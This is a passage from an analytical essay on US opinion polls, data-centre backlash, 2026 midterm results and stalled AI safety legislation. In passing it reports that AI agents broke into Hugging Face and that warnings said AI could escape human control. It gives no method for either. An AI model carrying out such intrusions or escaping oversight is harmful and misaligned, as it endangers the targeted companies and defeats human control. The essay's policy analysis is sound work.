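Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". A voter can list only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in 40 years may still put this month's rent first. She may also doubt that any candidate would act on the risk. But a politician who wants votes will draw much the same conclusion as if she didn't care.

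This poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may have become more salient afterwards, but the November surveys suggest it did not become a leading issue. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

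### What the 56% measured

One NBC exit-poll result seems to contradict this. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the same finding as about data centres alone, with 23% calling them crucial and 33% major. A reader who sees only the first version could easily mistake the result for a vote on AI safety.

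Voters could also call as many issues major as they liked. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes a figure of 74% for the war with Iran, and CBS News (2026) gives about 90% each for the cost of living and government corruption. All three figures are higher than the 56% for data centres. The four add up to about 310%, so the average voter called about three of these issues major.

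No exit poll appears to have asked why data centres mattered to people, but earlier surveys give some idea. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another poll, in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 21% named lost jobs.

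In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), survey researchers report that they asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words. They also found that 65% opposed local data centres.

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
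| Utility costs | 10% |

People cited electricity costs far less often here than in the Quinnipiac poll, probably because people agree with most of the reasons a pollster suggests but write down only one or two themselves. Distrust of AI makes up about a fifth of the reasons in the table. If the same were true of voters in the exit poll, about 11 of the 56 points would reflect distrust of AI, and not all of that would be fear of catastrophe. This is a rough guess, since one person can object to a data centre because of both its noise and what its computers might do.

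According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But a dispute over a local site could also turn people against AI, so this link doesn't show which view came first.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted than the exit poll, because voters answered a single question on each. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres, by the survey researchers' count, though other tallies differ. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and none limited what AI companies may build elsewhere. They reached the ballot where opponents had organised, so the results can't show what the whole country would have chosen.

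### Incidents, warnings and party competition

The September warnings came too late to have prompted two bills in Congress. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was already working in July with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that he said would address "catastrophic risks", and the House audit bill also dates from July. The employees' letter appeared only three days before the end of that month, which left little time for it to have prompted either bill.

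The attack on Hugging Face is more likely than the September warnings to have started the push for legislation. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders on 16 September put the attack first and called it a turning point. Their organiser, Don Beyer, then cited both the cyberattacks and the warnings from inside the companies. Twenty advocacy organisations also cited both in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a US group that campaigns for AI regulation. By the standard applied earlier to the 2023 statements, the claim that lawmakers used the September warnings to argue for legislation is documented, the claim that the warnings made the issue more urgent is plausible, and the claim that they started the push is unsupported.

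The incidents and the warnings also reinforced each other. A prediction that AI could escape human control is easier to believe after AI agents have broken into a company, and the break-in looks more ominous when a researcher resigns. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it, while 26% called such warnings marketing, but an actual attack is harder to dismiss that way. This resembles the start of a policy window, except that the senators had no agreed bill ready and the president opposed restrictions.

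Party competition may explain more of the change in public opinion. In an analysis reposted by prorevnews (2026), Pew found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI had fallen by nine points since 2023, to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats had grown to 51%. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, and this reversal was under way more than a year before the September warnings. It fits the theory of elite cues, because Trump returned to office during that period and embraced the industry. Democrats might equally have grown suspicious of AI because he embraced it.

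YouGov's polls are weak evidence that Trump's September posts widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because the March and September questions differed. In March, the parties were nine points apart on whether technology might end the human race. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious on 18–21 September, a gap of 24 points. "Very serious" is a more demanding answer than "somewhat concerned" in the March poll.

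Republican voters had not simply adopted Trump's view. Public First found that 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 44% of Trump's voters favoured a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. However, Public First polled from 13 to 15 September and Trump posted on the evening of the 14th, so many respondents could not have seen his posts. The firm's polls in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France also found majorities who saw at least a moderate risk, so widespread fear can be explained without American party politics.

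Jacobson and colleagues found that support for a bill depends on how its sponsors describe the problem. This helps explain why some Republicans in Congress still joined the calls for regulation. The House letter, three of whose ten signatories were Republicans, emphasised cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and national security, which are concerns Republicans can raise without criticising the industry as a whole.

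Schiff's time-series study, completed before ChatGPT, found little sign that the public led policymakers' attention to the ethics of AI. The same seems true of catastrophic risk in 2026. Senators were drafting a bill by July, weeks after only 6% of voters had named AI as a top issue, so they were probably not responding to voter demand. The public does seem to have led on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had said Texas would be the centre of AI development, but after local opposition grew he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres.

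### What had become law by December

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California's rules for independent auditors of AI products | Law since September |
| Local limits on data centres | Voters approved nearly all in November; some are only advisory |
| White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September; voluntary and unenforceable |
| House bill requiring security audits of the most powerful models | Proposed in July; not law by the election |
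| Thune and Klobuchar's Senate bill | No committee action before the election |

The Senate bill seemed closest to success just as the warnings peaked. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go and concerns from Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

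By 29 September the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and January when the old Congress still sits (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Even then he would need the bipartisan agreement he said was missing.

Cruz had spoken of "catastrophic risks", and Klobuchar wanted government experts to test models, so both accepted that there was a danger. The talks failed because the negotiators could not agree on what to do about it. Agreement may be hard partly because the signatories of the advocates' letter wanted the government to set binding standards and let states pass stricter laws, while AI companies usually prefer a single national standard.

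### New members or changed minds

AI legislation will have better prospects in the new Congress, mainly because Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell, who questioned the bipartisan bill, would normally chair the committee. The majority can change without any re-elected Republican having become more worried about AI. Similarly, Lee, Moretti and Butler's study of close House elections found that votes in Congress depended mostly on who had won the seat.

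Demand for a law on frontier AI did not win Democrats the election. CBS News (2026) called the election clearly a referendum on Trump, whose approval was 38% in early exit polls, and cited anger about the economy. An analyst quoted by the Free Press Journal thought it looked more like a referendum on AI. The AP poll supports CBS's view, since about four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and the main issues were economic and political.

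Opposition to data centres may have helped some Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who dislike Trump may oppose data centres because he promotes them, in which case their opposition would be a result of their vote choice rather than a cause.

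Some sitting politicians changed their positions, but that is weak evidence that they changed their minds. Abbott turned against data centres after a public backlash, in an election year. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt was "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott still lost the election. His case shows that voters can push a politician to act against a policy he had championed, but there is no sign that expert arguments persuaded him.

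Control of Congress does not guarantee a law either. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats' clearest electoral incentive is to act on data centres and electricity bills, which they could do without regulating the most capable models. The first votes on AI safety in 2027 will provide better evidence of persuasion, because researchers can compare the votes of returning and newly elected members. They can also check whether the returning members held the same positions before July 2026.
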